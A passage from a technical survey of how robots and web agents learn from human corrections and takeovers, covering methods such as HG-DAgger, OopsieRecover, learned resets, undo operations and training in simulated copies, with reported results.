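Both methods helped. With 200 test situations, the 2.8-point gap between them is too small to rank them. As in the household replays, a short correction after the mistake did about as well as going back. But going back took no extra work in this test, because the program just replayed fewer actions. A physical robot would have to move back by itself and return any displaced objects to their places.

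Unlike in the household replays, the student did better when it tried again without advice, probably because most of these mistakes weren't its own. Random disturbances to a robot's movements caused the trouble in 127 of the 200 situations, and a person caused it in another 31. Only 12 came from $\pi_{0.5}$'s own failed attempts, and it recovered from these just 30% of the time.

Four robot models on a second platform showed the same pattern more clearly. Each recovered from 15–20% of the situations it had created, while the best other model for each set of situations recovered from 58–70%. Part of this gap is a selection effect, because the situations came from attempts that the original model had failed. Still, a different model could recover from many of them.

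The benchmark excludes permanent damage and situations that four test models almost always or almost never solved. It therefore can't show how often a robot's mistakes are recoverable in ordinary use.

### Taking over before the damage

When damage would be permanent, the operator has to act before it happens. In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the human decides when to take over and supplies training actions only while in control. Kelly and colleagues also used the takeovers to learn a safety threshold for the student's uncertainty, above which the trained student is likely to perform badly. The method beat both DAgger and behaviour cloning in simulated and real driving.

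A takeover also gives information about the steps before it. If the operator let the robot continue for a minute and then grabbed the controls, the early steps were probably acceptable and the last few probably weren't. Jonathan Spencer and colleagues based *Expert Intervention Learning* on this idea. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the predicted future cost of robot action $a$ in state $s$. Training pushes $Q$ below a threshold $B$ for the steps the operator let pass, and above $B$ for the steps just before the takeover. The student also learns from the operator's actions, as in HG-DAgger.

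This way of locating the error takes little effort, because nobody has to review the attempt afterwards. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) notes that the update covers the whole region around a takeover, which fits people's expectation that a robot won't repeat a mistake they have corrected.

However, the signal is imprecise. On a robot that receives 50 commands per second, an operator who reacts half a second late intervenes 25 commands after the error. A distracted operator may let bad steps pass, which then count as acceptable, and a nervous one may intervene during good steps, which then count as bad.

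Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieRecover*, use the steps before a takeover to learn when the same correction should apply again. The operator also describes the problem in words, such as that a mug should stay upright when the robot puts it on a plate. From the description and the recorded movements, a vision-language model writes a short program with two parts. A *gate* $g$ is 1 when the rule applies, for example near the plate, and 0 otherwise. A cost $c$ measures the violation, here the tilt of the mug. The alarm threshold is the lowest cost recorded just before any takeover while the gate was open:

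$$\tau = \min_i \;\min_{t\,:\,g(s_{i,t}) = 1} c(s_{i,t}),$$

where $i$ runs over the takeovers and $t$ over the steps just before each one.

If the lowest tilts before three takeovers were 15, 12 and 5 degrees, the threshold is 5 degrees. This guarantees an alarm for every recorded takeover, but one overcautious operator can make the system so sensitive that it steers the robot away from harmless movements.

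When the robot acts alone, the model proposes several movements, a learned predictor estimates where each would take the objects, and the system picks the one with the best score. The robot model doesn't change. With five to eight corrections per task, real robots using this system made 61.0% of the possible progress on their tasks, compared with 35.1% with the next-best method. The system can only choose among movements the model proposes, so it can't help when all of them are bad.

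Other recent methods differ in who decides to stop and when:

- In *Res-HIL* (2026), the operator steps in when a movement is likely to cause failure, damage or an unrecoverable state, and hands control back once the robot can recover.
- In *MoE-DAgger* (2026), the robot stops by itself, holds its position and waits for a correction. The corrections for two pushing tasks took only 113 and 128 seconds of active human control. This count leaves out rejected attempts and retries.
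- In *PACER* (2026), the robot takes computers apart, and the operator corrects it only after an attempt has failed or nearly failed. The correction starts at once from the state the robot has reached, so nobody has to recreate it.

Waiting for the failure is safe only when the resulting state can be repaired. PACER excludes attempts that someone had to stop for safety and cases where the operator was unsure. As with failed replays, this removes some of the most difficult errors from the training data.

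Stopping too often can also do harm. In RoboRecover, both types of help worked better when a monitor chose when to apply them. *Body and Soul* (2026) describes a related result from a system called RESCUE. Comparing different continuations from the same saved state showed that unnecessary interventions can disrupt attempts that would have succeeded.

### Large robot models trained on corrections

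Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained $\pi^*_{0.6}$, a large vision-language-action model, to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. The robot attempts a task, and a person records whether it succeeded. In some attempts, an operator takes over to correct mistakes. The training data can contain the whole attempt, including the mistakes.

To tell good actions from bad ones, a second model learns to predict how many steps remain until success. Suppose it predicts 100 remaining steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 90. The robot has used 50 steps to make 10 steps of progress, so its action gets a score, or *advantage*, of

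$$-50 - 90 + 100 = -40.$$

If the later prediction were 40, the score would be $+10$. The training text marks each action as positive if its score exceeds a threshold for the task, and negative otherwise. The robot trains on both kinds of action and then acts with the "positive" mark in its input.

This resembles the definition of a setback, but uses a predicted number of remaining steps instead of the exact $L$. It estimates where a recorded attempt went wrong without restoring any state. Amin and colleagues show examples where the prediction drops at a visible mistake, but they don't report how often it finds the right moment.

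Training on the robot's own experience more than doubled the number of successful espresso drinks and difficult laundry items per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with training on demonstrations alone. It is unclear how much the human corrections contributed. Box assembly used 360 attempts with corrections and 600 without in each of two rounds, and the number of boxes per hour doubled. On T-shirts and shorts, two rounds without corrections raised output by 50%. In a separate test, also without corrections, the robot learned to stop folding a shirt with its collar facing down and succeeded 97% of the time.

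Amin and colleagues don't expect corrections alone to fix every problem. A takeover disrupts the attempt, its quality varies even among experts, and it does little to teach speed. They use corrections mainly to remove large mistakes and show the robot solutions it wouldn't find alone.

Their method always marks human corrections as positive, and *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) does the same for humanoid robots in shops. This is risky if the operator is clumsy. *BEE* (2026) is more cautious. It predicts how consistently humans would correct the robot in each direction of movement, and keeps the robot's actions close to the human's only where the corrections agree. It averaged 91.2%, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two reinforcement-learning methods.

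The robot's steps before the correction also need separate treatment. *RePO-VLA* (2026) warns against training on the steps that led to a failure as if an expert had chosen them. One of its comparison methods therefore keeps only the corrective part and treats it as a new episode, which is the robot equivalent of masking the student's own turns. With the full method, success at folding a towel rose from 30% to 60% when the data doubled, and to 70% when it doubled again.

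### Robots that learn to reset themselves

All these methods still need people. Amin and colleagues list resets among the tasks people perform for their system, and *HIL-UMI* (2026) notes that the cost of robots and operators limits how many users can collect corrections in parallel, and in how many places.

A robot can learn to do the reset itself. In *Leave No Trace* (2017), Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues trained one policy to do the task and another to return to the starting state. The reset policy estimates how likely it is to get back after a proposed action. If this estimate is too low, the robot abandons the attempt and returns while it still can, which prevents some irreversible mistakes. In simulation, the method reduced the number of manual resets.

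The estimate is least reliable where it matters most, because the robot usually has to take an irreversible action, or something very similar, at least once to learn that it is irreversible. This is acceptable if the robot gets stuck in a corner and a person can free it, but not if it drops a glass. Even a reset policy that succeeds 95% of the time needs a person to step in about once every 20 attempts.

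Later work avoided a separate reset policy by choosing tasks that undo each other. Abhishek Gupta and colleagues showed in 2021 that a robot hand can practise several related tasks in turn, starting each where the last one ended. Together, the tasks must cover every state the robot is likely to reach. According to *Agentic-Teacher* (2026), a system called RoboClaw runs attempts that reset themselves and uses the results to improve large robot models.

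A learned reset usually leads to a range of starting states. This is enough for practising the whole task but not for comparing two actions at the exact moment of an error, because the objects will be in different positions each time. RaC has the same limitation.

### Undoing actions on the web

Web agents can often reverse a mistake with an ordinary action, such as taking an item out of the basket or restoring a deleted file from the bin. Database designers use the same idea for long operations that they can't cancel as a unit. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed pairing every step with a *compensating* step, so that a program can undo a half-finished operation by running the compensating steps in reverse order. In 2024, Shishir Patil and colleagues proposed GoEX, a system for language agents that lets people inspect the effect of an action and then undo it, and limits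 the possible damage when the action can't be undone.

During training, the program could undo steps instead of resetting the task and replaying the good ones. If the first harmful step was the third of five, the program would reverse steps five, four and three, and the teacher would then supply a better third step. When the error is recent, this takes few actions even in a long attempt, whereas replay would repeat every step before the error.

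But undo reverses only the effects the designer thought of. Cancelling an order may leave a confirmation email in the customer's inbox and a fee on the card. Another person may also have acted on the mistake, for example by replying to a message or editing the same document. The student's history would then no longer match its situation, as after an imperfect replay.

I know of no experiment that compares students trained with undo to students trained with full resets. The WebShop results suggest that correcting a reversible mistake can help. With the 1.7B student, PivotOPD's score for partly correct purchases was only 1.2 points above that of RLSD, the best rival on this measure, but its rate of fully correct purchases was 14.1 points higher. One plausible reason is that the student learned to fix a wrong option before buying the product.

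The safest design is to review the final click before it is executed, as the localiser in MiRL does with terminal commands. The reviewer then has to predict the click's effect instead of observing it, but a false alarm only delays the task.

### Practising in a copy

Another option is to let the student make its mistakes in a simulated copy of the environment, where a program can restore any state exactly. *DreamVLA* (2026) uses this to train humanoid robots. When the student fails, an expert policy starts from a state in the failed attempt and demonstrates a recovery, and the program keeps only successful recoveries. The expert can read the simulator's full state, while the student receives only camera and sensor data.

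Even in a simulator, restored states need to be checked. RoboRecover required the positions of the robot's gripper and the objects in a replayed state to be within 2 millimetres of the original, because small differences can change how a difficult contact develops. In the validation test, 97.3% of the states passed, far more than the 34% of terminal prefixes that MiRL could reproduce. Neither figure measures how closely a simulator resembles a real kitchen.

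Because of that difference, developers often return to the real robot at the end. Recova, another system that *Agentic-Teacher* describes, develops task and recovery behaviour in *digital twins* (simulated copies of a particular workspace), then refines the policies with DAgger on the real robot.

For web agents, the equivalent is a cloned or generated website. *Speculative Rollback Correction for Quality-Diverse Web Agent Imitation* assumes that the program can reset and replay the environment, which the paper describes as normal for self-hosted and generated sites. Its results therefore don't show how well the corrections would transfer to a live shop or mail account, where pages change and other people act.

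Training in a clone can also teach the student to take permanent actions carelessly. If the verifier checks only that the right person received the message, an attempt that first sent it to two wrong people may still pass. Those messages do no harm in the clone, so nothing trains the student to avoid them unless the verifier also checks for unwanted effects.

Where no clone exists, a model can predict what an action would do. In WebDreamer, developed by Yu Gu and colleagues in 2024, a language model describes the likely result of each candidate click before the agent chooses one. An agent can use such predictions to compare actions at a located error without touching the real site. However, errors build up when the model predicts several steps in a row. If each prediction is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all ten steps of a ten-step prediction are right about 60% of the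 time. A predictor is therefore more useful for checking the next action than for testing whether a correction would have completed the task.
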